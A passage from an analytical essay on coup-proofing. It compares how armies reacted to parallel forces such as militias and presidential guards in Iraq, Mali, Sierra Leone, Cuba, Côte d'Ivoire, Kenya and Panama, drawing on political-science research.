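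Arif acted on 18 November. He had the support of his brother's division and the First Division, of the head of the military police, and of Yahya and Tikriti, two of the officers Saadi had tried to expel. His proclamation ordered the army "to assume full control of the capital". Its second paragraph dissolved the National Guard and told every member to surrender his weapons to the nearest army unit or risk execution on the spot. At daybreak aircraft bombed the Guard's headquarters in Baghdad, and tanks and motorised infantry joined the attack. Army units attacked the Guard elsewhere in the country at the same time. Arif was in control within hours. Country Studies calls the coup bloodless, but that seems unlikely given the air raid on Baghdad.

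### The Guard, the party split and Nasser

Destroying the Guard was clearly one of the army's main aims. Arif singled it out in his proclamation, and senior officers had already asked for its abolition. But the army had tolerated it for nine months. If its only worry had been that the Guard would become too strong, it would have done better to attack in the spring, when the Guard was much smaller.

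The party split explains the date better. By 18 November Saadi was in Madrid, Jawad and Shabib were in Beirut, and the Guard's commander had been defying his dismissal for more than two weeks. This gave an army that wanted to be rid of the Guard an unusually good opportunity. The split also gave some Ba'athist officers a reason to join the coup. A civilian faction had just tried to expel Yahya and Tikriti from the party, and they could expect another attempt if that faction recovered with the Guard's support.

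The Guard and the split are hard to treat as separate causes because the party was partly arguing about the Guard. Saadi used it to build a popular following, while Jawad's group worried that it was frightening the officers. Because of the Guard, Saadi's removal put armed men on the streets of Baghdad and gave Arif an emergency to deal with. Without the Guard, the removal might have been just another change of party leadership.

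The quarrel with Nasser matters less for the timing. Iraq, Syria and Egypt had agreed on 17 April to form a federal union. The agreement collapsed after Nasser's supporters attempted a coup in Syria on 18 July, and four days later Nasser attacked the Syrian Ba'athists in an angry speech. Country Studies treats the failure of the unity talks as the most damaging of the party's troubles, because the regime had based so much of its legitimacy on Arab unity. It must have made officers like Arif readier to see the party go. But almost four months passed before they did anything about it, and Nasser's hostility is a poor explanation for the help they got from Ba'athist officers. (Yahya may not have been much of a Ba'athist. In a later article, Sorby (2013) describes him as having little or no commitment to the party.)

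The party's later account, *Revolutionary Iraq 1968-1973*, blames "rightist elements" that had infiltrated the February revolution. This explanation suited the party, which had returned to power in 1968 and had little reason to dwell on its militia.

Iraq is also hard to classify because the coup's leader, Arif, was already the head of state. Powell and Thyne's definition requires an attempt to unseat the sitting chief executive. Arif's action fits if that term covers the people who actually governed, but not if it refers only to the man with the title, since he was then a president using the army to remove his own ruling party. The first reading is more useful here because the party that built the Guard lost power. The Guard had never protected Arif, and he gave up nothing by destroying it. He asked Yahya to form a government on 20 November, and by the spring of 1964 he had outmanoeuvred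 the remaining Ba'athist officers too.

### Mali's Popular Militia

Mali's first president, Modibo Keïta, also distrusted his army. Many of its soldiers had served France before independence in 1960, and his socialist government suspected that some were still attached to France. In 1962 the government founded a party militia. *Legitimacy and Colonial Legacies*, part of a history of West African armies based on diplomatic archives and interviews with soldiers, describes its recruits as illiterate and unemployed young people, chosen in the hope that they would be more obedient to the party. Keïta's son-in-law helped organise them, and Czechoslovak, Soviet and Chinese advisers trained them. Western officials thought the militia was disciplined and very loyal to Keïta, but militarily mediocre. Its members had personal weapons, which they left after hours with the local gendarmerie, the military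 force that policed the countryside.

Before the coup the militia had about 1,200 members in the capital, Bamako, and the nearby garrison town of Kati, and another 2,800 elsewhere. The army had started with only about 1,300 men in October 1960, but it had since added a parachute regiment and other units, so it is unclear which force was larger in 1968. But the army was better armed, because it had Soviet tanks.

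The party's militia suppressed protests, looked for economic crimes and spied on party members. This work made it many enemies, because the government was forcing farmers to sell their crops to the state at low prices and many had turned to the black market. The militia became one of the main reasons people were dissatisfied with the government.

Soldiers disliked the militia too, but it took on unpopular work that the army wanted to avoid. The gendarmes were not spared such work. In February 1966, those in northern Mali reportedly refused to harass party members into attending meetings, and a senior officer travelled there to discipline them.

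Keïta had other ways of controlling the army. He planted informers in it, made officers join the party and promoted them for political reasons. He also sent soldiers to work on collective farms, which they hated, and some of those who refused went to prison. But he gave them good pay, benefits and equipment, and seems to have thought this would be enough to keep them loyal.

Military coups in Upper Volta and Ghana in early 1966 made Keïta more suspicious. In 1967 the government gave more money to the militia and the other internal security forces, and slightly less to the army. A Committee for the Defence of the Revolution was also taking over from the elected assembly, which the government dissolved in January 1968. As with Nkrumah's guard, the militia's age at the time of the coup depends on the starting date used. Counted from 1962, it was an established force, but it had been gaining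 strength at the army's expense for less than two years.

### 18–19 November 1968

In the summer of 1968 Keïta returned from a month in the Soviet Union and told the dignitaries at Bamako airport that there would never be a coup in Mali. By the autumn the French ambassador saw growing conflict between the army and the militia. He had also noticed that soldiers avoided operations against protesters, and he thought they might side with the protesters in future.

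On the evening of 18 November, while Keïta was on the presidential yacht on the Niger, about 40 army officers met in a villa on the edge of Bamako. Time magazine reported the following week that they were under pressure because of rumours that the militia was about to arrest many of them. After a heated debate they formed a 14-man National Liberation Committee of captains and lieutenants. Troops then moved into the city with half-tracks and T-34 tanks, arrested most of the government's leaders and the army's own chief of staff, and disarmed the militia. When the yacht docked, soldiers seized Keïta, who had suspected nothing. He died in detention in 1977.

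The coup was bloodless. If militia members were still leaving their weapons with the gendarmerie after hours, most of them would have been unarmed when the tanks arrived, which may have helped prevent bloodshed.

### Why Mali's officers acted

The new rulers said they had stepped in to correct the government's economic failures. South African History Online's *President Modibo Keita of Mali is deposed by the army* also cites growing financial problems and an especially poor harvest in 1968. Mali was in economic trouble. Time put annual income at about $40 a head and the trade deficit at $38 million in 1966, almost twice its usual level.

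However, *Legitimacy and Colonial Legacies* treats the economy as a pretext for the coup. GDP grew by 10% in 1968, and soldiers lived so much better than most Malians that they could hardly relate to the country's poverty. A 10% rise is hard to reconcile with a terrible harvest in a country where about 95% of people were subsistence farmers, so one of these claims is probably wrong. In any case, the worst year was 1964, when GDP fell by more than 20% and the army did not attempt a coup.

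Fear of arrest explains the date of the coup much better. It also gave the officers a respectable excuse, and a magazine article published within days of the coup may have repeated their version. Soungalo Samaké, aide-de-camp to Moussa Traoré, the lieutenant who became Mali's new leader, wrote in his memoirs that Traoré had contacted him four months earlier. If he remembered correctly, the rumours cannot have started the plot. French officials believed that Traoré and three other officers at the Kati military academy had planned the coup. The rumours may still have determined its date or persuaded some of the doubters in the villa.

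Mali's officers had a particular reason to fear the militia, because it was outside the army's chain of command and Keïta could use it to arrest them. Ordinary soldiers might have refused to arrest large numbers of their own officers, and some gendarmes had already refused to do the party's policing.

Malian soldiers interviewed for *Legitimacy and Colonial Legacies* said that popular discontent with the militia had been a major driver of the coup. Their account flatters the army by presenting it as acting on the people's behalf, but other evidence shows that the resentment was real. The French ambassador reported growing friction at the time, and most of the population was relieved when the new government abolished the militia. However, the resentment had existed for years, so it cannot by itself explain why the officers acted in November 1968.

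Some of the plotters were also thinking about their careers. Keïta's promotions had caused rivalries among senior officers, and the troops despised their commanders' involvement in politics. The lieutenants locked up their own chief of staff, so they were doing more than defending the army against a militia. In January 1969 the new committee retired the army's fourteen most senior officers to make room for younger men. Time mentioned strong hints that France had also encouraged the coup, but gave no details.

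De Bruin uses Mali as her example of a popular militia. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* reports her finding that coup attempts are more likely in the year after a government creates such a militia. Mali doesn't fit that pattern well, because its coup came six years after the militia was founded.

### How the two militias compare

The Iraqi Guard grew almost sevenfold in six months, while Mali's militia took about six years to reach 4,000 members. The army moved sooner against the faster-growing militia, as a theory of preventive coups would predict. But the Ba'ath Party was also falling apart in 1963, and two cases are too few to separate the effect of the party's troubles from that of the militia's growth.

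Officers had been openly slighted in both countries. In Iraq a civilian politician blocked the senior commanders' demand to abolish the Guard, and the Guard's commander then ignored his dismissal. In Mali the slights came more from the party than from the militia. Soldiers had to dig fields and live among informers, and by November 1968 their officers expected young militiamen to come and arrest them.

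The clearest similarity is how weak both militias were when the army attacked. Neither had the army-grade weapons that Quinlivan thought a parallel force needed. Despite their numbers, Wandawi's men could not counter tanks and aircraft. Nkrumah's much smaller guard put up far more resistance when it was attacked.

This makes it less likely that either army struck because it feared losing a future battle. Another 10,000 lightly armed guards in Baghdad would hardly have changed the army's chance of success. The militias mainly threatened the officers' authority, careers and freedom, which did not by itself make a coup urgent. Both armies waited, and something else determined when they acted.

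Arrests and purges are an exception, because a plotter who is in prison or has lost his command cannot lead a coup. If Keïta's militia had arrested the officers in the villa, their chance of success would have dropped to almost nothing. Yahya and Tikriti faced a milder version of the same danger when Saadi tried to expel them. Even a militia that is useless against tanks can provoke a preventive coup if officers believe it will arrest them before they act.

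Mali's neighbour Guinea had a similar militia but a very different result. President Sékou Touré, another socialist with Soviet support, restricted his soldiers' access to ammunition after the coup in Ghana. He set up popular militias in October 1967, and by April 1970 they had about 8,000 members, compared with 4,800 soldiers in the army. American officials warned that his efforts to control the army might provoke the coup he was trying to prevent.

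In February 1969 Touré's government announced that it had discovered a plot by parachutists. French officials thought the plot was genuine, although the evidence against some of the men Touré executed was thin. The Americans then conceded that he had probably been right that doing nothing was riskier. In 1970 the militias played the main part in defeating a Portuguese-led attack on the capital, and Touré stayed in power until he died in 1984. He had kept ammunition away from his army. Keïta's army, by contrast, had working tanks, and Keïta's militia left its guns with the gendarmes.

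## Sierra Leone, Cuba and Côte d'Ivoire: parallel forces that survived their first years

Ghana, Iraq and Mali show that an army can overthrow rulers who build a parallel force, but not how often this happens, because all three cases were found by searching for coups. If rulers had created 50 parallel forces and five had provoked a coup, someone who read only about those five would think that creating such a force almost always led to a coup, although 45 of the 50 had not.

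De Bruin's book compares Ghana and Mali with Sierra Leone under Siaka Stevens (1968–1974) and Cuba under Fidel Castro (1959–1965), which The Strategy Bridge describes as the book's successful cases. Côte d'Ivoire is also a useful comparison because its parallel forces were older than the state. Three cases are too few to establish how often new parallel forces lead to coups, but they can show what these rulers had that Nkrumah and Keïta lacked.

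### Sierra Leone: the coup attempt came first

Stevens had good reason to distrust soldiers. His party, the All People's Congress, narrowly won the March 1967 election, but Time reported that army officers deposed him after only ten minutes as prime minister. The army's commander was trying to keep the losing government in office. Other senior officers soon removed the commander and formed a junta, which neglected the army's lower ranks. In April 1968 sergeants, privates and police patrolmen overthrew the junta and called Colonel John Bangura home from the embassy in Washington. Bangura handed power to Stevens, who had been in exile in neighbouring Guinea.

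The CIA's *Sierra Leone Handbook* (1972) lists unreliable security forces, with the same ethnic and regional divisions as the rest of the country, among the worst problems Stevens inherited. At first he used one part of the army against another. In 1970 a group of ministers from the Temne, one of the two largest ethnic groups, left his party and founded their own, which Stevens banned. According to a chronology archived by UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, he then sent soldiers from three smaller northern groups to arrest Temne officers. He also began to bypass Bangura, a Temne with links to the banned party, and deal with Bangura's deputies instead.

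Bangura attempted a coup on 23 March 1971, and Stevens survived two attempts on his life. The coup was poorly planned. Other officers stepped in, and while they debated what to do with the government, Stevens fought back with the help of loyal officers.

The CIA handbook implies that troops from Guinea helped Stevens regain control, but newspaper reports from that week suggest that they arrived after the danger had passed. The Press' *Sierra Leone confusion* (1971), in a New Zealand daily, reported on 25 March that loyal soldiers had put down the attempt while Guinea's forces were on alert across the border. The Press' *Sierra Leone crisis GUINEAN TROOPS GUARD STEVENS* (1971) reports that they crossed on 28 March, five days after the coup attempt, to prevent another one. They formed a tight cordon around Stevens's residence. By then, Bangura and six other senior officers were under arrest.

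So the Guineans helped Stevens less in defeating the coup than in what he did afterwards. Any officer who wanted to try again would have had to fight foreign soldiers with no friends or career prospects in the Sierra Leonean army. Stevens may have planned for this, since he had recently made a trip to Guinea that observers thought might have military significance. He soon declared a republic and became its first president.

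Fyle (1994), in *The Military and Civil Society in Sierra Leone*, dates Stevens's parallel force, a Cuban-trained armed police force called the Internal Security Unit, to 1973. He quotes the historian Mac Dixon-Fyle, who wrote that Stevens wanted "a veritable counterpoise to the regular army". Bangura can't have been reacting to a unit created two years later. He may still have acted preventively, because Stevens was arresting his fellow Temne officers and plainly meant to sideline him.

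### What the army did about the new unit

The army resented the Internal Security Unit but did nothing about it. Fyle describes the military as "piqued" by the attention the unit received, and spending on the unit rose substantially after 1974. But Stevens kept most soldiers unarmed, with their weapons in a closely guarded depot. Fyle's source for this was Bankole Thompson, the country's solicitor-general at the time.

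Senior officers controlled the depot, and Stevens gave them reasons to keep it locked. In 1974 he changed the constitution to give the head of the army, Brigadier Joseph Momoh, and the head of the police seats in parliament with cabinet rank. Top officers received the same perks and kickbacks as civilian politicians. Stevens also promoted officers from minority groups, particularly the Koranko, to counterbalance the two large groups, the Temne and the Mende.

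This arrangement partly solved the commitment problem. Officers have little reason to believe a promise about budgets five years away, but Momoh already had his cabinet seat, and Stevens could not have taken it back without an open quarrel. Stevens later went further and installed Momoh as president in November 1985. However, the seat came a year after the unit did, so it can't explain why the army stayed quiet in the first few months, and the locked depot is a better explanation for that period.

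Junior officers got little from this bargain. In March 1991 rebels invaded from Liberia, and the government had to arm ordinary soldiers and send them to the front under young officers. At the end of April 1992 some of those officers, led by Captain Valentine Strasser, overthrew Momoh. The police unit was by then about nineteen years old, so this was not a coup against a new force. The coup suggests, however, that the depot had protected the government at least as much as the police had.

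### Building after a failed coup

Artem Kyzym, of the University of Gothenburg, argues that Stevens's sequence is common. In *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, Kyzym proposes that dictators are more likely to step up counterbalancing after a failed coup attempt, and uses Sierra Leone and Turkey as examples.

The statistical test is a difference-in-differences design, which takes the change in countries that experienced an event and subtracts the change over the same period in countries that did not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dictators who survived a coup attempt went from an average of 1.0 parallel forces to 1.5, while other dictators went from 1.2 to 1.4. The estimated effect would be 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 forces. The subtraction removes any permanent difference between the two groups and any trend they shared.

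Kyzym found a statistically significant but moderate effect. The method assumes that without the failed coup, both groups would have changed by the same amount. That is debatable because coup attempts don't happen at random. A dictator who is quarrelling with the army is more likely to face an attempt, and probably more likely to be planning a new guard anyway.

Turkey shows how thoroughly a ruler can weaken an army after a failed coup. HSToday's *The Legacy of Türkiye's Most Contested Coup Attempt* cites a defence ministry estimate that participants in the July 2016 attempt made up about 1.5% of the armed forces. The government went far beyond them, dismissing, detaining or investigating more than 150 generals and admirals and dismissing over 20,000 personnel by 2025. GIGA, a German research institute, describes President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan as purging the military and counterbalancing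 it with a network of paramilitary forces. Officers who might have objected to those forces had often already lost their posts or had good reason to keep quiet.

A failed coup helps a ruler by exposing some of the disloyal officers, providing an excuse to arrest them, and showing waverers that their colleagues may not follow. In Sudduth's model of purges, the officers' chance of success has dropped at this point but will probably recover. A failed coup also frightens the ruler, however. Dictators may build parallel forces afterwards because it is safer then or because they want protection more, and Kyzym's main estimate would look the same either way. That estimate measures when dictators build these forces and does not directly measure how often armies retaliate.

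### Cuba: hardly anyone left to object

After the dictator Fulgencio Batista fled Cuba on 1 January 1959, Castro replaced the defeated army with his guerrillas instead of taking command of it. Revolutionary courts had some of the old army's officers shot, and most of the others lost their positions, went to prison or left the country. When Castro founded a popular militia in late 1959, and an interior ministry with its own armed units in 1961, the regular army consisted largely of his former guerrillas.

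The men who had the most to lose from these new forces therefore no longer commanded any troops. The new army had its own dissenters, including Huber Matos, a guerrilla commander who ran Camagüey province. He resigned in October 1959 and spent twenty years in prison for it. But his complaint was about the growing influence of Communists, and he had no established officer corps behind him.

Cuba is a weak test of whether new forces provoke coups, because there was barely an old army that could have staged one. The case is also of limited use to most rulers, who can't start by winning a revolution. De Bruin classifies the Cuban force as paramilitary police, the same category as Stevens's unit. But Castro also had a mass militia, so it is hard to credit his survival to the choice of police.

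### Côte d'Ivoire: forces inherited from France

Félix Houphouët-Boigny, the first president of Côte d'Ivoire, had parallel forces from his first day in office. When the country became independent from France in 1960, it already had two police forces, a youth organisation called the Civic Service, and a gendarmerie on the French model. In *The Colonial Roots of Structural Coup-Proofing*, Mehrl and Choulis (2021) write that the gendarmerie technically belonged to the defence ministry but answered directly to the president, and that its main job was to patrol and defend Abidjan, then the capital. De Bruin's definition of a counterweight excludes forces under the defence ministry, but Mehrl and Choulis count the gendarmerie because it took its orders from the president.

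The guard's departure from army command alarmed officers in Ghana about the future. Ivorian officers faced no similar change, because their army had existed alongside a gendarmerie from the start. They had no earlier, stronger position to defend, and so no reason to rush into a coup.

The gendarmerie could still threaten the army. After a disputed election in 2000, it backed the civilian Laurent Gbagbo against the country's military ruler, who had taken power in a coup in December 1999. That coup shows that inherited forces had not made the country immune to coups.

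Mehrl and Choulis argue that this inheritance was typical of French colonies. France policed its empire with gendarmes and locally recruited irregulars, such as the Goumiers of Morocco, who served as both rural police and mountain troops. Britain relied more on professional volunteer armies and began promoting local officers earlier. A newly independent French colony thus tended to have parallel forces already in place and a young army still under French officers, who had little reason to resist those forces. A former British colony had to create a parallel force while a more confident army watched.

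The main comparison for Côte d'Ivoire is Ghana, which borders it and resembles it in population and economy. The Akan are the largest ethnic group in both. Ghana inherited no gendarmerie, and its governments after Nkrumah's fall largely gave up counterbalancing. The contrast between the two officer corps is weaker than it sounds, because most of Ghana's officers were still British at independence. The confident army that Nkrumah provoked had therefore developed mostly under his own rule.

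Their other example of a British-trained army resisting a parallel force, Sierra Leone in 1967, is also doubtful. Fyle and the CIA handbook both explain that year's first coup as an attempt to overturn an election result.

### How large the French effect is

Mehrl and Choulis used De Bruin's data on 65 developing countries from 1960 to 2010, with up to 2,940 country-year observations. They examined whether a country had more than the average of 1.13 parallel forces, meaning at least two. Former French colonies were three to seven percentage points more likely to have that many. When Mehrl and Choulis matched them with similar countries, the difference rose to about 12 points.

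For Côte d'Ivoire at independence, their model gives a 73.0% probability of heavy counterbalancing, compared with 44.6% if Britain had ruled it. This gap of 28 points is much larger than the average effect of three to seven points, probably because models of this kind produce their largest changes when the probability is near 50%. In most years, a country's recent history nearly determines whether it will counterbalance, so its colonial past can change the probability only slightly.

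From the 1960s until the mid-1990s, France armed friendly rulers in its former colonies, kept bases there and sometimes intervened to save them. The link between French colonial rule and heavy counterbalancing was strongest just after independence and again once this policy had ended. Mehrl and Choulis infer that rulers protected by French soldiers had less need of extra forces of their own. If so, outside protection can partly replace a parallel force, as well as make one safer to build.

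Some rulers later changed the status of forces they had inherited. Niger's gendarmerie and Mali's national police became independent of the armed forces in the mid-1990s. Nkrumah had made roughly the same change to his guard in 1965. An inherited force can therefore become a new parallel force when it leaves army command.

Mehrl and Choulis's models only faintly support Kyzym's argument. A coup attempt in the previous ten years was not clearly associated with heavy counterbalancing. This doesn't refute Kyzym, because they combined successful and failed attempts, and their measure would not capture a ruler who went from no parallel force to one. In a further check, they found that former French colonies had fewer coup attempts. Earlier findings on this are mixed, and some studies found more coups in former French colonies than in former British ones.

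### What made it safe

Judging by these cases, four conditions might let a ruler create a parallel force safely: a weakened army, protection by foreign troops, inheritance from a colonial power, and a police role for the new force. Guinea's president also survived after setting up militias in 1967.

| Country | Army weak beforehand | Foreign troops protecting the ruler | Inherited force | Police force | Army overthrew the ruler who built it |
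|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, 1973 | Yes | Yes, from 1971 | No | Yes | No |
| Cuba, 1959–65 | Yes | Not at first | No | Partly | No |
| Côte d'Ivoire, 1960 | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Guinea, 1967 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Ghana, 1965 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Iraq, 1963 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Mali, 1962–68 | No | No | No | No | Yes |

A weak army is the only condition that all four survivors shared. Guinea's president did not rely on foreign troops, an inherited force or a police unit, but he had restricted his soldiers' access to ammunition before he founded the militias. The army's weakness is therefore the best candidate explanation for survival, though seven cases chosen partly for their outcomes can't establish it.

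The argument also risks being circular, because any army that fails to rebel can look weak afterwards. The evidence from Sierra Leone, Guinea and Cuba avoids this problem, since the locked-up weapons and the dissolved officer corps are facts that don't depend on what the armies did next. The evidence from Côte d'Ivoire is much weaker because it rests on a general claim about armies in former French colonies, and two of those armies, in Dahomey and Upper Volta, seized power easily in 1965 and 1966.

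Parallel forces clearly did not have to be inherited to survive, and Mali shows that inheriting one force did not protect another added later. Keïta also inherited a gendarmerie from France, which the army tolerated, but the army disarmed the party militia he had added himself. This fits the idea that officers react more to new forces than to old ones. However, Keïta also lacked the French protection that Houphouët-Boigny had, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

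The effect of the police role is the hardest to judge. It might well help, because police have everyday work that soldiers mostly don't want, and a ruler can present a new police unit as a response to crime or riots. But every new police force in the table stood beside an already weak army. A better test would be a heavily armed police force created beside a united and well-equipped army, and none of these cases provides one. It also seems unlikely that Stevens's officers mistook his unit for ordinary police, because its men helped the ruling party win elections and, in January 1977, led an attack on a college whose students had protested against him.

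Weakening the army first leaves it less able to fight a war. When the rebels came in 1991, Sierra Leonean soldiers told a British journalist that they had run away because they had nothing to defend themselves with. The government could arm them and risk a coup, or leave them unarmed and risk losing the war. It armed them and was overthrown about a year later.

A ruler who survives the dangerous early period also has a second armed force with its own position to protect. After President Mathieu Kérékou of Benin lost the 1991 election, his presidential guard faced disbandment, and several of its factions responded by attempting coups.

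## Kenya 1982 and Panama 1989: coups against an established parallel force

A parallel force that survives its first years should start to protect the ruler who built it. The Strategy Bridge lists Kenya under Daniel arap Moi and Panama under Manuel Noriega among De Bruin's examples of counterbalancing that affected the outcome of a coup attempt. Both attempts failed within a day. But the regular army did most of the fighting that saved Moi, and in Panama the units on both sides belonged to the same military.

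### Kenya, 1 August 1982

Kenya's parallel force was the General Service Unit (GSU), a heavily armed police force that dated from British rule. The men who tried to overthrow Moi came from the air force, not the GSU or the army. They were junior airmen under Hezekiah Ochuka, a senior private, and the entire air force had only 2,500 men, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Kenya setting up new Air Force*.

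The Standard's *A not so secret coup and needless deaths* traces the plot to airmen at the Nanyuki base in March 1982, who then recruited, with little secrecy, throughout the air force and in parts of the army. UCDP's *Kenya*, an entry in a Swedish database of armed conflicts, cites a report that at least two coups were at an advanced stage of planning and that this was an open secret in Nairobi. The airmen struck while most of the army was in the north, practising for a Somali invasion.

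A few army helicopter pilots came back early, landing on the evening before the coup at Embakasi, a base near Nairobi's international airport that they shared with the air force. The two services got on badly, and airmen there often refused to salute army officers, but that night they saluted. These details depend on the pilots' memories 42 years later, as told in The Citizen's *Secrets of 1982 coup that shook Kenya* (2024).

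Shooting broke out at Embakasi at about 1 a.m. Airmen held a group of soldiers and civilians on the tarmac for a quarter of an hour, then drove towards Eastleigh, an air base in the capital. The rebels controlled Eastleigh by about 3 a.m. According to the historian Charles Hornsby, they also took Nanyuki, the international airport, the post office and the state broadcaster. Between 6 and 6.30 a.m. they announced on the radio that they had overthrown the government.

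Moi was at his farm, and the plotters seem to have made little effort to find him. His people hid him in a maize plantation while a trusted police officer went to the nearest barracks to check whether its troops were loyal, which they were.

At about 7 a.m. Lieutenant Colonel Chris Kitundu arrived at Embakasi with orders to take the base. He had roughly 20 soldiers against nearly 200 armed airmen. His pilots went to get weapons for two helicopters. Kitundu, who had served in the air force until 1979, told the senior captain that he would kill people if he had to. The airmen, who had played no part in the plot, surrendered without a shot being fired.

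Then the GSU attacked Kitundu's men, presumably thinking that rebels still held the base. The helicopters drove the GSU off, and the pilots flew to another barracks for help in case it came back. This mistaken attack is the GSU's best-documented action of the day. Surf Wiki credits the GSU with later helping the army regain control of Nairobi, but it is a weak source that copies a Wikipedia article.

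The army's deputy commander, Mahamoud Mohammed, led the main counterattack. His troops stormed the broadcasting station between 9.30 and 10 a.m., and the broadcaster whom the rebels had forced to announce the coup announced its defeat. Horsby thinks this helped to end the bandwagon effect, in which people join whichever side seems to be winning. Later that morning army helicopters fired rockets into the operations centre at Eastleigh. Ochuka fled in a transport plane and landed in Tanzania at about 3 p.m.

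The rebels had planned to attack the GSU too. According to Horsby, they loaded two fighter planes with bombs to drop on the army and GSU headquarters, but the bomb loaders sabotaged the weapons and the pilots dropped them over forests. The Christian Science Monitor's *Kenya clears up after failed coup by Air Force* reported at the time that planes had bombed the GSU's headquarters and killed an unknown number of people. Horsby's version is probably right, since the newspaper relied on early reports and repeated a claim that a colonel had led the rebellion.

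Horsby puts the official death toll at 159 and unofficial estimates at between 600 and 1,800.

The GSU was a true parallel force, but it does not seem to have decided the outcome. It may have helped most by staying loyal. The airmen had expected both the army and the GSU to join them. If the GSU had done so, they would have had trained ground troops in Nairobi while most of the army was hundreds of miles away. Instead they had surprise, some aircraft, and many men who were drunk and looting.

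Moi disbanded the air force and put Mohammed in charge of a new one. Moi had survived the coup attempt mainly because the army chose to save him, and Horsby writes that the country was effectively under military rule for weeks afterwards.

### Panama, 3 October 1989

Noriega ruled Panama as commander of the Panama Defense Forces (PDF), which included the army, navy, air force and police. Major Moisés Giroldi, who led the 1989 coup attempt against him, commanded the 4th Infantry Company, which guarded Noriega's headquarters, the Comandancia. Giroldi had helped defeat a coup attempt in March 1988, and Noriega was godfather to his son.

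After the 1988 attempt, Noriega purged his high command and created a council of loyal captains and majors. He promoted Giroldi but gave him no seat on the council, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Noriega Not in His Office, Coup Plotters Discovered*. The same newspaper's *U.S. Policy Viewed as Flawed in Wake of Another Coup Failure* reported that several officers in Giroldi's company had missed promotion that summer.

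The U.S. Army Center of Military History could reconstruct the attempt almost hour by hour because American troops still had bases along the Panama Canal and Giroldi asked for their help. On Sunday 1 October he told two CIA officers that he had his own company, a riot-control company and the cavalry squadron. The commander of Battalion 2000, an elite unit based about 25 miles east of the capital, had agreed to stay out of the coup. Giroldi expected the 5th and 7th Infantry Companies and a special anti-terrorist unit to fight for Noriega, and he wanted the Americans to block two of the routes to the Comandancia. He planned to persuade Noriega to retire. General Maxwell Thurman, who had taken over the American command the day before, suspected a trap.

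Giroldi postponed the coup from Monday to Tuesday because Noriega was not coming to the Comandancia on Monday. On Tuesday he told his company about the plan only minutes before Noriega arrived. Fighting began at around 8 a.m. Within 90 minutes, Time reported, the rebels had seized the building and trapped Noriega in a small part of it. (The Los Angeles Times reported the next day that he had never been there, but the American military histories contradict this.)

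The rebels failed to cut off Noriega's communications, and either he or someone with him called in loyal units. Goodgame (1989), in *Who Lost Noriega?*, reported that the rebels let him contact his mistress, who called the troops. At about 10 a.m. the Americans learned that the 7th Company was flying into the city from its base 55 miles to the west, so blocking the bridge on that route would not stop it. The company's first troops attacked the Comandancia, failed, and began talking to the rebels to gain time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Just Cause* adds that the 6th Company also flew in.

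Battalion 2000's commander, Major Francisco Olechea, waited for more than two hours. At about 10 a.m. his troops left their base for the capital to rescue Noriega. Giroldi's widow later called Olechea a turncoat. Some American officials suspected that he changed sides because nobody had assured him in time that the rebels had caught Noriega. The rebels did not announce the capture on the radio until 11.30.

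At 11.01 Thurman ordered his forces to seal off Fort Amador, which trapped the 5th Company in its barracks and the anti-terrorist unit on a nearby island. This neutralised two of the three units that Giroldi feared most, but his coup still failed. As the loyalists attacked, Noriega, who was free to walk about and talk, shouted at Giroldi to shoot him or kill himself, but Giroldi did neither. The coup was over by about 1 p.m., and Giroldi was dead within a day.

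None of the units in this fight was a parallel force in the strict sense. XVIII Airborne Corps' *Panamanian Defense Force Order of Battle* places the 4th Company, the cavalry squadron, Battalion 2000 and the 6th and 7th Companies under the same ground-force staff. The anti-terrorist unit had a separate special-operations command, but both it and the presidential guard were part of the PDF. Even Panama's civilian militia, the Dignity Battalions, was under PDF control, according to the Pro-Government Militias Database.

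The strict definition works poorly for a ruler who commands the armed forces himself, because every unit reports to him. Noriega had separate elite units at different bases and could call on their commanders against one another, which gave him some of the benefits of counterbalancing. But Panama is better evidence about divisions within an army than about forces outside it. According to the order of battle, the 4th Company and the cavalry squadron were both responsible for protecting the Comandancia, and both commanders joined the coup.

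### Coordination and resistance

One of the two main explanations for how a parallel force makes coups fail is that it makes coordination harder. Officers in a single army meet all the time, so a conspirator can sound out colleagues without attracting much attention. The commanders of separate forces rarely meet, and a colonel who suddenly befriends the head of the armed police will look suspicious. Each extra approach also adds to the risk of betrayal. If one approach in ten reaches somebody who reports it, a plotter who must approach five commanders has a 59% chance of avoiding detection, and one who must approach ten has a 35% chance.

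The other explanation is that the parallel force resists the coup. Even if the plotters can talk to it safely, they have trouble convincing its members that it has a future. A new government has reason to disband the force or reduce its status, for fear that the ousted ruler will rally it. The members can foresee this and may decide to fight. This is the same commitment problem that leads armies to strike early, except that here the plotters are the ones who can't make a credible promise. The members' fear is reasonable, since Ghana's new rulers disbanded Nkrumah's guard and Mali's abolished the militia.

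Kenya looks more like a failure of coordination. The airmen counted on support from forces they had not properly won over. Captain Joseph Muiruri, one of the helicopter pilots, blamed Ochuka's failure on poor command and communication and on involving so few officers. However, the plot was already an open secret, so the plotters could hardly have recruited many more people safely. The GSU's reasons for staying loyal are unknown, so its behaviour is not good evidence for the resistance explanation.

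In Panama, Giroldi did secure a promise of neutrality from Battalion 2000 beforehand, but Olechea broke it. According to the Army history, the battalion feared reprisals if it stayed neutral and Noriega won. This differs from the fear of demotion in De Bruin's theory because the threat came from the ruler, not the plotters. Olechea's long wait also suggests that he wanted to be on the winning side.

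The 7th Company fits the resistance explanation better, because it attacked while the outcome was still very uncertain. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Giroldi and his partners wanted to replace Noriega's friends in the senior posts, so officers who had done well under Noriega had something to lose. But no source records what the company's men were thinking, and they may simply have obeyed the man who was still their commander.

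Noriega rewarded loyalty after the coup failed. The captain of the 5th Company, who had kept his men in their barracks when American troops appeared outside, loudly celebrated Noriega's victory and became a major. The PDF disbanded Giroldi's company.

### The test on sixteen coup attempts

De Bruin bases her conclusion that resistance matters much more than coordination partly on sixteen case studies. According to The Strategy Bridge, they cover twelve failed coup attempts and four successful ones.

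Case studies are a sensible way to investigate this, because a table of coup outcomes cannot show why a particular battalion fought or stayed in its barracks. But with so few cases, much depends on how the researcher classifies each one. Moving two of the twelve failures from resistance to coordination would lower resistance's share by 17 percentage points. Panama could be classified as resistance because Battalion 2000 fought the rebels, or as coordination because the rebels failed to tell Olechea that they had Noriega.

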